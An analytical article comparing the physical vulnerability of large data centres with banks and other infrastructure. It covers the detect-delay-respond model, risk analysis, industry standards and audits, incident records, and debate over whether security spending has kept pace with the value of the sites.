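# The physical vulnerability of large data centres, compared with banks and other critical infrastructure

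## What a data centre consists of and how a guarded site works

A data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses computers and the power, cooling and network links they need. Bank transfers, tax returns, medical records, video calls and nearly all large-scale work in artificial intelligence (AI) run on machines in these buildings. Fire, explosives, vehicles, armed intruders and, in wartime, missiles and drones can damage a data centre, as they can damage a bank, a nuclear plant, an electricity substation or a telephone exchange. Governments, insurers and operators now have practical reasons to ask how exposed data centres are and how they compare with these older kinds of infrastructure. Answering that requires knowing what the sites contain and how security engineers judge whether a guarded site can withstand an attack.

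### What stands on the site

Most large data centres look like warehouses of one or two storeys. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the industry, notes that people use "data centre" for anything from a room with a dozen computers in an office block to a campus the size of several dozen football pitches. It classes a site as large when its power capacity exceeds ten megawatts, roughly the demand of 10,000 American homes.

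The computers, or servers, have no screens or keyboards. They sit in rows of racks, which are metal cabinets about the height of a door, in the data halls. Everything else on the site exists to keep the halls running. Electricity comes from the public grid, from generators on the site, or from both, and equipment near the halls lowers it to a usable voltage and distributes it. If the grid fails, batteries take over at once, and diesel generators start if the failure lasts more than a couple of minutes.

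Servers turn electricity into heat, which a cooling system carries out of the building in air or water to keep the halls at about 18 to 27°C. According to *Energy demand from AI* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), servers use about 60% of a modern data centre's electricity on average, while cooling uses from 7% at an efficient cloud site to over 30% at a less efficient enterprise one.

Fibre-optic cables connect the halls to outside networks. In shared buildings, telecommunications companies connect their lines in a space called a meet-me room. Operators in a control room monitor the machinery, and security staff watch the doors.

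Few people work at a data centre once it is built. Lightcast (2026), a labour-market analyst, estimates 50 to 400 permanent staff per data centre, compared with 1,000 to 10,000 during construction. The largest new campuses employ somewhat more. Quartz (2026) reported that Meta expects to keep about 500 of the roughly 5,000 people building its site in Louisiana.

Operators duplicate much of this machinery because even short interruptions cost them money. A site with "2N" redundancy has a complete second set of power, cooling and network systems, so the computers keep running even if the first set fails entirely. The Uptime Institute, an auditing company, certifies sites in four tiers, from about a day of downtime a year in the lowest to about half an hour in the highest. The tiers describe how well a site tolerates breakdowns. A spare generator can take over when another will not start, but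 it is little help if a fire reaches both.

### Owners, tenants and clouds

A data centre's building, its computers and the service they deliver may belong to three different companies. In a company-owned (or "enterprise") data centre, an organisation such as a bank or ministry runs its own machines in its own building. Most of these sites are small; Pilz and Heim put the typical one at about a tenth of the size of a shared site. The owner of a colocation site provides the building, power, cooling and guards, and rents space to many customers, who install their own machines in anything from a single rack to a whole floor. A cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft rents out the use of computers over the internet. It may keep these computers in its own buildings or in colocation space. It spreads them over geographic regions and, within each region, over availability zones, which are groups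 of data centres that are meant not to fail together.

Who decides how strong a data centre's physical security should be depends on how the site is owned and run. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) advises organisations on physical security. According to its *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023), the operator is responsible for the perimeter, site and building in most operating models. A company that owns its data centre sets the level of security from its own risk assessment. Elsewhere, the level should meet customers' expectations and attract new customers. Colocation customers learn the details of a site's security under a non-disclosure agreement when the contract goes out to tender. However secure the building, NPSA holds customers responsible for limiting access to their own equipment in the data hall.

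AI has led to another type of site, with much the same parts on a larger scale. The IEA estimates that a traditional data centre draws 10 to 25 megawatts, while a large AI data centre can draw more than 100. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, reports in *AI data centers* that the record size for a single AI site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest sites are AI training campuses, built so that tens of thousands of chips or more can work on one model.

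Those chips have to exchange data very quickly, so engineers pack them close together. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the power demand of one current AI rack at over 100 kilowatts, about ten times that of an ordinary rack. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid runs through metal plates fixed to the chips. Power density is still rising, and IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that by 2027 a rack the size of a large refrigerator could have the peak demand of 65 households.

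Developers also choose sites for these campuses based on where they can get gigawatts of electricity, often with gas turbines on the site. Building farther away adds a few milliseconds of delay, which hardly matters for most AI work. Secrecy offers the campuses little protection. Thousands of construction workers from many firms pass through, and vetting them all is hard. The cooling equipment is large enough to see plainly in satellite images, and Epoch AI concludes that nobody could hide a project of this size the way the United States hid the Manhattan Project.

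### Four kinds of loss

A data centre can be vulnerable to different kinds of loss. An attacker may hurt people, destroy equipment, interrupt the service that customers depend on, or steal data or hardware.

These losses can occur separately. A power fault can stop every service in a building and leave the machines unharmed. A thief can steal a disk without any customer noticing. A fire can gut a hall while customers lose only a few minutes of service, provided that failover, the transfer of work from a failed site to a working one, succeeds. Because the permanent staff is small, an attack on a finished data centre could be very expensive and hurt nobody. A planner whose first concern is casualties also has to consider the years of construction.

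Destroyed equipment is costly and slow to replace. In *When data centres become targets*, Oliver Jabbour of the World Economic Forum cites estimates by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield that developing a data centre in the United States costs between $9.3 million and $15 million per megawatt. He adds that rebuilding has to wait until construction crews and scarce parts are available and new power and cooling systems have been tested. The computers add much more to the cost. Epoch AI puts the cost of construction and computing equipment for OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, at $32 billion.

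An insurer may therefore care most about the equipment, a hospital about the service, and an AI company about preventing the theft of a trained model. The same walls and guards protect all three interests, but not equally well.

### Detect, delay, respond

The standard approach to guarding sites comes from the protection of nuclear material. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, expanded their 1977 report into a design method that listed detection, delay and response among the basic functions of a safeguards system. Mary Lynn Garcia, who worked at Sandia, turned the approach into the field's standard textbook, *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (Garcia, 2007). Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which has more than 450,000 assets to protect, from staff to radioactive material, still uses the same three functions to design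 and score its protection.

Detection requires a sensor to pick up an intruder, the alarm to reach somebody, and that person to confirm that it is real. Garcia is sceptical of cameras on their own. In an interview with the trade publication IPVM (Purvis, 2013, *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed*), she cited research that a person can watch up to four monitors for about 20 minutes before losing effectiveness. She wants a sensor to raise the alarm and a camera to show an operator what set it off. Delay comes from fences, doors, locks, vehicle barriers and distance. Response means that people arrive who can stop the intruder.

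What joins the three functions is a race between two clocks. The intruder's clock runs until the theft or the damage is complete. The defender's clock starts at the first alarm and runs until responders reach the intruder. Training slides by Aragon (2013), in *Physical Protection System Design*, another Sandia engineer, call the resulting rule the principle of timely detection. The site can interrupt the intruder only if

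*delay remaining after first detection > response time*

where the response time includes the minutes that somebody spends checking the alarm and calling for help.

In an invented example, a sensor at a data centre's fence detects an intruder, and the barriers between the fence and the equipment delay that person for four minutes. If the site relies on the town police, who need ten minutes from the alarm, they arrive six minutes too late to prevent the damage. If the operator keeps its own response team on the site, and the team needs three minutes, it arrives with a minute to spare, even with the same fence, doors and sensor.

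That minute is easily lost. If the control room operator spends an extra ninety seconds deciding whether a fox set off the alarm, the three-minute response becomes four and a half, and the team arrives too late. The position of the sensor matters just as much. If the first sensor is on an inner door, with only two of the four minutes of delay behind it, the intruder has already used the other two unnoticed, and a team that would otherwise have arrived in time is late. As Garcia puts it, "delay without detection is not effective". A high fence that nobody monitors adds to the cost of the site but doesn't add to the delay after detection.

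A US military design manual, *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), gives the example of a site whose barriers delay an intruder for slightly over eight and a half minutes. That is more than enough if the response force arrives in five minutes, but too little if it takes eleven. Garcia applies the same reasoning to ordinary premises, where an owner needs more than 20 minutes of delay if the police take 20 minutes to arrive. An owner who cannot build that much delay can sometimes remove what is worth stealing, as a shopkeeper does by emptying the till at night.

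An operator can use the inequality to judge whether responders will arrive in time, but not whether they will win. Two unarmed guards who reach an armed group within three minutes satisfy the inequality but may be unable to stop the group. Aragon treats the ability to stop attackers separately, as neutralisation, and calls it very difficult to measure, so planners rely on expert judgement, exercises and computer simulation.

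The value of barriers also depends on whether the attacker intends theft or sabotage, which is deliberate damage meant to stop a service. Barriers on the way out can still stop a thief, who has to leave with the goods, but by then a saboteur has already done the damage. Some attacks leave hardly any time between detection and harm. Guards cannot stop a missile, and much of the protection against a vehicle bomb has to come from stand-off distance, the space between the building and the nearest point that a vehicle or stranger can reach.

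All of this assumes that someone has decided whom the site must stop. Nuclear regulators and weapons laboratories do so in a design basis threat, an official description of the capabilities and intentions of the attacker that a facility must be able to defeat. Livermore tests its systems against such a description, in simulations and full exercises, and sets the level of protection for each asset by the consequences of losing it. Protection has to hold along every route the described attacker might take, because strength on one side of a building is of little use if another side is weak. A company that runs its own data centre has to write the description itself, in the risk assessment that NPSA mentions, and if it assumes a weak attacker, almost any site will look safe.

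### Why an exposed site may see no attacks

A site that could not stop a determined intruder may still go decades without an attack, because vulnerability is only one part of risk. In its dictionary of risk terms, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2010) treats risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. For deliberate attacks, threat is the likelihood that somebody makes an attempt, which depends on both intent and capability. Vulnerability is the likelihood that the attempt, if made, succeeds. Consequence is the resulting harm to people, property, trade, the organisation's ability to do its work, or public confidence.

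Suppose that 90% of attacks on one site would succeed, but the chance that anyone tries in a given year is 1 in 10,000. At a second, better-guarded site, only 5% of attacks would succeed, but the yearly chance of an attempt is 1 in 100. Multiplying threat (the chance of an attempt) by vulnerability (the chance that it succeeds) gives a yearly risk of 0.009% for the first site and 0.05% for the second, so the better-guarded site is more than five times as likely to suffer a successful attack. A lack of past incidents is therefore weak evidence that a site is well defended, and showing that someone could walk in does little to establish that anyone will.

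Threat is the hardest of the three to estimate, because attacks are rare and past frequencies are a poor guide to a new kind of attacker. DHS describes a break-even analysis, which instead finds the lowest threat at which a security measure pays for itself. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that new barriers cost $1 million a year and cut the chance that an attack succeeds from 80% to 30%, and that a successful attack would cost $400 million. The barriers are then worth buying if the operator expects more than one attempt in 200 years. A board or a regulator can debate whether that rate is plausible without having to know the true figure.

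Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence is a convenient way to calculate risk, but it can mislead for terrorism because the three affect one another. The US National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) rejected the simple product as a calculation tool for terrorism for this reason, though it accepted the three quantities as a sound way to break risk into parts. Unlike floods, attackers look for targets that are weak and where an attack would have a large effect. If a country moves its payments and government records into a handful of buildings, it raises the consequence of losing them and may therefore raise the threat as well.

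Better defences can also send attackers elsewhere, which DHS calls threat shifting. For example, barriers around one government building may make its unprotected neighbour the target. Switching targets may take the attacker more time or money, or increase the risk of discovery. Still, a low threat reflects attackers' present choices, which can change faster than operators can build defences.

An operator can reduce risk by hardening the site or by adding redundancy. Hardening reduces vulnerability by making the site more difficult to enter, damage or destroy. It can protect the staff, the machines and the data as well as the service, but only against attacks no stronger than the designers planned for. Redundancy reduces consequence by providing other systems that keep some of the service running after a loss, even if a whole building is destroyed, whatever the cause. It does not protect the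 people inside, and every further copy of the data is another that could be stolen. DHS suggests that redundancy may deter some attackers if they see that a strike would not have the effect they want. Redundancy also depends on the spare site surviving. Two data centres that share a power line, or are within range of the same weapons, may fail in one event, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Jabbour warns that back-up arrangements that rely on neighbouring sites can fail in this way.

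## The view that data centres are already well protected

The large cloud companies say they have hardened their sites, so that an intruder would have to pass several barriers while guards watched, and that they can keep a service running from another site if one fails. Sam Prudhomme of Accelevation, a supplier of data-centre equipment, wrote in a 2023 column for Data Center Knowledge that with several layers of security and identity checks, it is "virtually impossible" for an outsider to reach the machines without permission.

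### From the fence to the rack

Operators arrange their security in rings, so that anyone who gets through one meets another. Google's *Protecting the world’s data with industry-leading security* lists six layers. The first is a fence with signs at the edge of the property. The second consists of an anti-climb fence, a vehicle crash barrier, overlapping thermal cameras and guards who patrol day and night. The third is the building entrance, where people pass several checkpoints with badges and iris scans. The fourth is a security operations centre where staff monitor the site at all hours, the fifth is the server floor, which has its own identity checks, and the sixth is a locked room where staff crush old disks. Only four of the six are barriers between the street and the servers. The operations centre detects intruders, and the disk-crushing room protects data from theft but does not protect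 the building from attack.

Microsoft describes much the same arrangement, with nondescript buildings behind tall steel and concrete fences, bollards, patrols and biometric checks. Everyone goes through full-body metal screening when entering and leaving the server area, and cameras film the front and back of every rack. When a door alarm goes off, the system shows the control room live video, the pairing of sensor and camera that Garcia recommends.

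Operators put much of their effort into controlling who may enter. *Data Center Controls*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), requires employees to apply for access, give a business reason and name the layer of the building they need to reach. Their permission expires after a set time. Microsoft reviews its access lists every quarter and requires visitors to sign a non-disclosure agreement and stay with an escort. The title of Wong (2020) gives the figure for Google: *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center*. When so few people are allowed inside, a stranger is easier to notice and fewer insiders could pose a threat.

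Google (2024) also plans for cases where the outer layers of security have failed, or where the attacker is an employee authorised to be on the floor. Some racks have locked enclosures with alarms. If a rack door and then a machine's case open unexpectedly, software can wipe sensitive data, cut the rack off from the network and move its work to other machines. These measures should prevent a thief from getting readable data, but they would not stop a vandal from breaking the machine.

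Nearly all data centres have guards. *Physical security* (Heslin and Lawrence, 2019), a report for the Uptime Institute, cites a 2017 survey of about 50 of the institute's members in which 94% had guards around the clock and all had cameras. At most sites the guards are unarmed, especially outside the United States, and they are generally trained to call the police in a confrontation.

The cloud companies describe security that is close to the best case. Ascierto and Traver (2021), in *Data center security*, another Uptime report, describe a range from government sites with moats and armed guards to small colocation sites where security is a single receptionist in the lobby. They rate the biggest cloud and government sites as most able to keep risks out. They rate colocation sites low, because so many customers and contractors are entitled to enter, and data centres that share a building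 with other occupants lowest. Security varies somewhat even within Amazon, as AWS's *Perimeter Layer* lists guards, fencing and intrusion sensors as features that depend on the location.

### What the standards grade

Customers can rarely inspect all these protections themselves, so operators point to outside standards and audits. Such standards date back to at least 1974, when the US National Bureau of Standards issued FIPS 31, a guideline on physical security and risk management for federal computer facilities. It covered natural disasters, power supplies, access procedures, off-site facilities, contingency plans and security audits. Today these topics are divided among separate standards.

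| Standard or guidance | What it grades | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| TIA-942 | Architecture, electrical, mechanical and telecommunications systems, each rated 1 to 4 | Certification firms licensed by the publisher |
| EN 50600 | Availability of power, cooling and cabling, and protection of each space, in classes 1 to 4 | Independent certification firms |
| Uptime tiers | Redundancy, in tiers 1 to 4 | The Uptime Institute |
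| ISO 27001 | Whether an organisation manages its information-security risks systematically; pass or fail | Independent certification firms |
| SOC 2 | Whether a company's controls suit their purpose and work; an opinion, with no grade | Independent accountants |
| NPSA guidance | Nothing; it is advice | Nobody |

Each of the six is voluntary unless a contract or a particular law requires it. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reported that data-centre owners in the United States have largely set the security requirements themselves, and that the Trump administration has given no sign of wanting new ones. Commercial pressure partly takes the place of law. According to *5 Data Center Dangers*, by the accounting firm BDO, an operator without recognised audit reports may face hundreds of security questionnaires from clients every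 year. Heslin and Lawrence add that cloud providers insist on high standards at the colocation sites where they rent space.

The TIA-942 standard comes from the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), an American trade body. TIA offers one certificate for design documents and another for a building that auditors have inspected. *ANSI/TIA-942 Conformity Certification*, from EPI, one of the licensed firms, lists physical security, fire safety and the choice of location as parts of the architecture rating. TIA publishes the results in a register, where the entry for a site in Curaçao, *Dataplanet N.V., Blue Nap Americas Data Center*, shows the top rating of 4 from March 2024 to March 2027. This single rating covers the whole facility, so a customer can't tell from it how the fences and guards scored.

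The European standard, EN 50600, comes closer to grading security itself. One part of it sorts the spaces in a data centre into protection classes, from areas open to the public up to rooms that only named staff with a need to be there may enter. The Uptime tiers do not grade security, so a better fence does not raise a site's tier.

ISO 27001 and SOC 2 both grew out of information security, and their audits reflect this. Microsoft lists eight physical controls that its SOC 2 audit covers. Four concern who may enter and how the company checks them, one surveillance, two the upkeep of power, cooling and similar systems, and one incident response.

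Of the six, only the British guidance is organised around kinds of attack. NPSA advises operators to deter, detect and delay forcible attacks, such as theft or terrorism, so that help can arrive before any loss. Against spies, who succeed by going unnoticed, it emphasises barriers, access control and detection close to the asset. It also recommends keeping sensitive design details off public planning websites and training staff to notice people scouting the site.

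### Five incidents in ten years

People who hold this view also point out that attacks on data centres seem rare. Prudhomme counted five reported cases of physical "sabotage or theft of equipment" at data centres from 2006 to 2016, and repeated the figure in the trade magazine Mission Critical. Neither column gives a source.

The figure probably comes from HostDime's *A Brief History of Server Room Heists* (2016), a hosting company's blog post that gives the same number for the same decade. The post reports that there appeared to have been five major data-centre heists in ten years, based on "a bit of research", and links to a press report on each. Four were in Britain, at Level 3 and Easynet in 2006, Verizon in 2007 and Vodafone in 2011. The fifth was at CI Host in Chicago in 2007. All five were thefts. If the figure does come from this post, "sabotage" was added later, without any search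 for cases of it.

The post does not define "major" or describe a search method, and the list is incomplete even for thefts. Pingdom's *Forget about hacking*, an older list by a website-monitoring company, includes a theft that HostDime left out, in which routers and switches were taken from a Cable & Wireless data centre outside London in July 2008, knocking the *Financial Times* website offline. HostDime also counted CI Host once, although by Pingdom's account burglars had hit that site at least four times since 2005. It compared its five hand-picked cases with a national count of more than 3,400 bank robberies in the United States in 2014 alone. The post ends by recommending the company's own data centres. Its count of five is best read as a minimum for thefts that reached the press, and not as an estimate of sabotage.

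The Uptime Institute's records are better evidence. In 2021 Ascierto and Traver reported that Uptime had not recorded one outage caused by sabotage in 27 years of collecting incident reports. This finding covers only outages, and they concede that unauthorised acts could lie behind some of the incidents Uptime recorded as human error. *Best Practices for Data Center Risk Mitigation in 2026* (2026), from Equinix, the largest colocation company, cites Uptime's later finding that outages became less frequent for the fifth year running. That trend includes breakdowns of every kind, so it may reflect good maintenance rather than good security.

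Intrusions are more common than sabotage. In the 2017 survey, members reported ten attempted and two successful intrusions onto sites over five years, plus four attempted and two successful breaches of infrastructure outside the building. Some trespassers mean no harm. One operator raised its fence after finding that local people were climbing it to take a short cut. In a 2024 survey by the Uptime Institute, 15% of 373 respondents named physical access among the most common causes of their data-centre cybersecurity incidents. These figures are hard to reconcile with the description "virtually impossible".

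Ascierto and Traver call the lack of incidents "a sign of success". It could equally mean that few people have tried, and there is no way to tell which from the record. But the same report warns that physical breaches and tampering were more likely than ever before.

### Audits and determined attackers

A site can pass most of these audits without anyone finding out whether it could stop a determined assault, and this is the main weakness of the operators' case. AWS says its external auditors may review camera footage, observe entrances and hallways, test electronic access devices, examine equipment and check how staff dispose of old disks. A good auditor will catch a broken door alarm or a former employee whose badge still opens the server room.

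Whether guards can interrupt an attack depends on how long the remaining barriers delay the attackers after the first alarm, and on how long the response takes. The audits that AWS describes do not measure either time. In their public accounts of their security, AWS, Google and Microsoft do not give these times or say whether their guards are armed. A site with perfect access records could receive a clean audit report even if its guards would only call the police and wait, and the police would arrive long after the attackers had finished.

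None of the standards in the table defines an attacker that a certified site must be able to defeat, as a design basis threat does for a nuclear plant. Some components do undergo physical tests. One colocation company in the Asia-Pacific region told Heslin and Lawrence that it had installed crash-rated fencing and barriers. Manufacturers earn that rating by having a vehicle driven into a sample, but it covers only the barrier. Compass Datacenters, which builds data centres, evaluates security products by whether they deter, detect or delay, according to its *Taking a proactive approach to data center physical security*. Someone must still arrive to stop an attacker who is not deterred.

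People in the industry accept part of this criticism. Ascierto and Traver list "Compliant does not mean secure" among their key findings. They recommend penetration testers, specialists whom a company hires to try to get past its security. Large cloud companies and financial firms use them routinely. Sometimes a customer or another department hires the testers, which makes them harder for the site's own staff to spot. A test can reveal that a guard lets confident strangers in, which a review of paperwork would miss. But testers try only to evade security, not to overpower it, and the results usually stay private.

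Operators have a sound reason to keep details such as a site's response time private, because attackers could use them. But outsiders then cannot distinguish a strong site from a weak one, so undisclosed security measures are not evidence that a site is well protected.

Their best reply is that existing protection is proportionate to the likely threat. Heslin and Lawrence report that most managers concentrate on unauthorised access and set terrorism aside as one of the least likely threats. Pool Re, Britain's terrorism reinsurer, gives them some support in its *Media and communications Sector terrorism threat assessment* (2026). It says any terrorist attack on a British data centre at present is "highly likely" (76 to 90%) to come from an individual or small cell using simple means such as fire or a vehicle. A more elaborate plot would give the police more chances to intervene. Fences, vehicle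 barriers, cameras and patrols are reasonable protection against simple attacks. However, Pool Re also sees a "realistic possibility" (40 to 54%) that terrorists in Britain could mount a sophisticated attack with firearms or explosives.

Operators rely on spare capacity to cope with anything that gets through the layers of protection. AWS says it keeps enough at its other sites to take over core applications if a whole data centre fails. Hardly anyone claims that the layers would withstand a state's weapons. After drones hit AWS data centres in the Middle East in March 2026, Brian Levine, a former US cybercrime prosecutor, told Bloomberg Government that a data centre could do little to protect itself from a bomb dropped by an F-16.

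## The view that protection has fallen behind the value of the sites

A data centre with fences, cameras and guards can still be badly protected if its contents have become far more valuable since its defences were planned. Critics of the industry think this has happened across the sector. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report on AI infrastructure from the American Security Project, a think tank, describes a "growing disparity" between the strategic importance of AI and the security and resilience of the infrastructure it runs on.

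### Why the critics think a gap has opened

The sums at stake have grown. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2% of the country's GDP. Governments also depend more on data centres. The American Security Project counts more than 440 documented uses of AI in the US public sector where the output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect citizens or national security. *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), from the foreign-policy think tank FPRI, adds that Pentagon networks rely on the same commercial power and servers as industry.

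Critics offer several reasons why protection did not keep pace. Bill Kleyman of AFCOM, an association of data-centre professionals, writes in *The New Front Line* (2026) that many operators treated physical security as a mature function that ran in the background: "Important, yes. Strategic, not always." He says the market has since forced a change of mind. New America's *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the attention given to energy supply left the security gaps understated. Rough (2025), in *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield*, argues that these facilities were not designed for an era of great-power competition. Greg Parker, who oversees data-centre construction work at the consultancy FTI, told Bloomberg Government that until recently "no one really worried about big boxes sitting in the middle of nowhere".

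*Special Compute Zones*, a policy proposal from the think tank IFP, calls the weak defence of AI against sophisticated adversaries a market failure, because the public has a stake in the outcome that developers and operators are ill-equipped to protect. An operator that budgets only for its own losses will spend too little on protection if much of the harm would fall on others.

Several former officials agree that the problem deserves more attention. Kiersten Todt, former chief of staff at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said in IT Brew's *Former CISA chief of staff warns that data centers face physical threats* that a physical breach can be as catastrophic as a cyberattack. Todt said the Department of Homeland Security concentrated on physical threats after September 11, 2001, but cyber threats later became the priority. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral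 who served on the National Security Council staff, told a House Homeland Security subcommittee that the resilience of data centres merits as much attention as the debate over building them, Bloomberg Government reported. Dave Wulf, formerly of Homeland Security, asked whether losing one site would also disrupt banks, pipelines and hospitals. CISA had set out to study such knock-on failures, but a partial government shutdown had stopped the work by April 2026. Others interviewed by Bloomberg Government suggested bringing security at data centres closer to that at nuclear plants.

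The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too* in November 2026. In it, Rajic (2026) calls data centres the invisible backbone of the internet and argues that, as the centres expand, policymakers need to consider protecting the buildings that daily life depends on.

All this makes a good case that data centres matter more than they did, but it is much weaker evidence about their defences. Todt's example of a physical attack was gunfire at electrical facilities in North Carolina, not at a data centre. The American Security Project relies partly on an AFCOM survey in which the share of professionals naming physical security as a leading threat rose from 40% in 2024 to 61%. That rise in concern could come from weaker defences, more frightening news, or both.

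### The suppliers' account

The most detailed complaint about the defences themselves comes from the companies that sell them. In October 2025 the Security Industry Association (SIA), a trade association for security solution providers (Peck, *SIA launches data centre advisory board*), published *Securing Data Centers*, a paper by Amy Dunton, managing partner of the firm Sulton Security. According to Dunton (2025), many data centres spend 5% or less of their construction budget on physical security, and major companies building at scale sometimes spend less than 1%.

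Dunton says that when costs overrun late in a project, builders look for savings, a practice known as value engineering, and often cut security first. What they cut tends to be retrofitted later. Designers also reuse specifications from other industries or from older data centres. Dunton describes cameras mounted 18 feet up that owners expected to recognise faces, and number-plate cameras set at angles from which they could never read a plate.

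Responsibility for installing a site's protection is often split between two contracts. The construction contract usually covers fences, gates and bollards, while the security contract covers cameras, alarms and door controls. Unless somebody is in charge of connecting them, they are installed as separate systems. A gate can then meet its crash rating even though the control room cannot monitor it, so it provides the delay in the detect, delay, respond model but not the detection.

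Fast construction makes these faults harder to catch. Companies now open large campuses in phases, so guards may have to protect a hall of live customer equipment while heavy construction continues next door. At some sites the perimeter systems are not ready when the first hall opens, and the owner relies on temporary measures until they are. The boom has also drawn in contractors who know shops or warehouses better than data centres. Bosch (2026), in *From Hot Aisles to Hyperscale, SIA Decodes Data Center Jargon*, reports on a new SIA guide that introduces security installers and consultants to how data centres work, so SIA evidently sees a need to teach its own trade.

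It is fair to question how far to trust the paper, which draws on accounts from manufacturers, installers and operators rather than a survey. Dunton does not say how many sites the percentages cover or how they were calculated. Security budgets are near 5% of the total in the text but 1–1.5% in an illustrative chart, a range described in a note as an older rule of thumb that many projects now exceed. Dunton also concedes that data-centre owners cut security less often than owners in other industries, because cuts can cause trouble with auditors.

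SIA's members would gain from bigger security budgets, and the sponsors of Dunton's paper, Motorola Solutions, Pavion and Plugout, sell to this market. Pavion has since used the figure in its marketing. In *Why Physical Security Is Critical to the Future of Data Centers*, Lemke (2026) says security may get "as little as 1–5%" of build costs and ends by inviting readers to contact the company. The stories of badly placed cameras and missing parts are more credible than the percentages, because they reflect poorly on the association's own industry. They show that such faults happen, but not how often.

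### What 1% and 5% would buy

A percentage is hard to interpret without the total. The Cushman & Wakefield estimates that Jabbour cited in April 2026 average about $11.7 million per megawatt across the markets surveyed. In the firm's August 2026 guide, the average is 21% higher than in the previous edition, from late 2024, according to IREI's *Data center construction costs rise 21% per-MW* (2026). The new range for the United States and Canada, excluding AI chips, is $8.9 million to $23.3 million per megawatt, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*. The *Midyear Outlook* from CBRE, another property firm, puts the most demanding builds at an average of $14 million to $16 million.

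For an imaginary 100-megawatt site, the estimates work out as follows.

| Cost per megawatt | Cost of the site | 1% for security | 5% for security |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9.3 million (low end, cited April 2026) | $930 million | $9.3 million | $46.5 million |
| $11.7 million (average, cited April 2026) | $1.17 billion | $11.7 million | $58.5 million |
| $15 million (high end, cited April 2026) | $1.5 billion | $15 million | $75 million |
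| $23.3 million (high end, August 2026 guide) | $2.33 billion | $23.3 million | $116.5 million |

Suppose the site is a square with 500-metre sides and therefore a two-kilometre boundary. At the average cost, 1% comes to $5,850 per metre of boundary, and 5% to $29,250. The money also has to cover the doors, cameras, alarms and control room, but even the smaller sum is a serious budget. Whether it is enough depends on what kind of attacker the owner wants to stop.

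### Why the share is a poor measure

Security's share of the budget can fall without anyone weakening the site. If the owner of that average site had spent $11.7 million on security, or 1% of the budget, and the total cost then rose by 21%, the same equipment at the same price would make up only 0.83%. Costs in the sector have risen in a similar way. CRE Daily reports that power infrastructure is now the largest single cost, at 21% of a build on new land, and that the price of switchgear, which controls and isolates electrical circuits, rose by 60% between December 2021 and early 2026. Counting the chips distorts the figure further. If the computers added a hypothetical but plausible $3 billion to the original budget, the same $11.7 million would be 0.28% of the total.

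Size has a similar effect. A second imaginary campus, with sides of a kilometre and a capacity of 400 megawatts, has four times the land of the first and, at the same cost per megawatt, four times the construction cost, but its boundary is only twice as long. If, for simplicity, all the security money goes on the boundary, an owner who spends the same $5,850 per metre needs $23.4 million. That is 0.5% of the budget, half the share needed for an identical fence at the first campus. This may partly explain why Dunton finds the lowest percentages among major companies that build at scale.

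A construction budget also leaves out most of the cost of guards, whose wages the operator pays every year after the site opens. Dunton reports that many operators want technology to reduce their reliance on guards, so a site could spend a high share of its building budget on security and still have few people to respond to an alarm. Where guards only call the police, the site depends on a force that may have had no part in planning it. Goldenberg (2026), in *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, wants police chiefs and sheriffs included in discussions about data centres, and wants the industry to help them plan and train. Dunton likewise recommends joint exercises and agreeing in advance how responders will get in. Such measures could save minutes in an emergency but would hardly change the share of the construction budget spent on security.

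Even the critics' proposals would devote only a small share of spending to protection. The American Security Project recommends investing at least $500 billion in AI computing by 2030, beyond what is already projected, and $2 billion in cyber and physical defences combined, which is 0.4% of the amount for computing. The $2 billion figure is weakly supported, since the report's only reference for it is a property adviser's general guide to data-centre costs.

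The Security Industry Association has since moved away from percentages. Its *Data Center Security Principles* (2026) set no minimum share for security spending and say that formal risk assessments, "not assumptions", should guide it. They also say that security staff should take part before a company buys land or signs a lease.

The break-even reasoning that the Department of Homeland Security describes gives the critics a better argument than the budget share does. In the earlier invented example, new barriers were worth buying if the operator expected more than one attempt in 200 years. If the loss from a successful attack rises from $400 million to $4 billion, the same barriers pay for themselves at one attempt in 2,000 years. An owner who sensibly declined them ten years ago might be wrong to decline them now, even if the threat has not changed. The argument holds even if no one has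 cut a budget, but it assumes that the possible loss from one attack grows with the value of the site, which is less likely on a campus of many separate buildings.

### The evidence that would decide it

Finding out whether protection is weak would require testing it. The most useful test would compare response time with remaining delay, for an attacker defined in advance. Exercises with the site's own guards and the local police could measure both. Simpler records would also help, such as whether the perimeter systems worked on the day the first hall opened. Dunton recommends witness tests, in which the buyer watches the equipment work before accepting it. Collecting those results would show whether the misplaced cameras are typical.

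"Fallen behind" is also a claim about change, so testing it would take comparable results from older and newer sites, or from the same sites some years apart. If new campuses stopped the defined attacker as reliably as old ones did, a shrinking budget share would be harmless. The critics would be right if new campuses failed more often, or if a realistic attacker had become stronger while the defences stayed the same.

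Neither Dunton nor the American Security Project cites any results of this kind, and the public security pages of the big cloud companies contain none. The American Security Project says that operators rarely report intrusions to the authorities or the public because no rule requires them to, which makes the scale of the problem hard to judge. Neither its evidence nor the scarcity of reports can therefore establish whether intrusions are common or rare.

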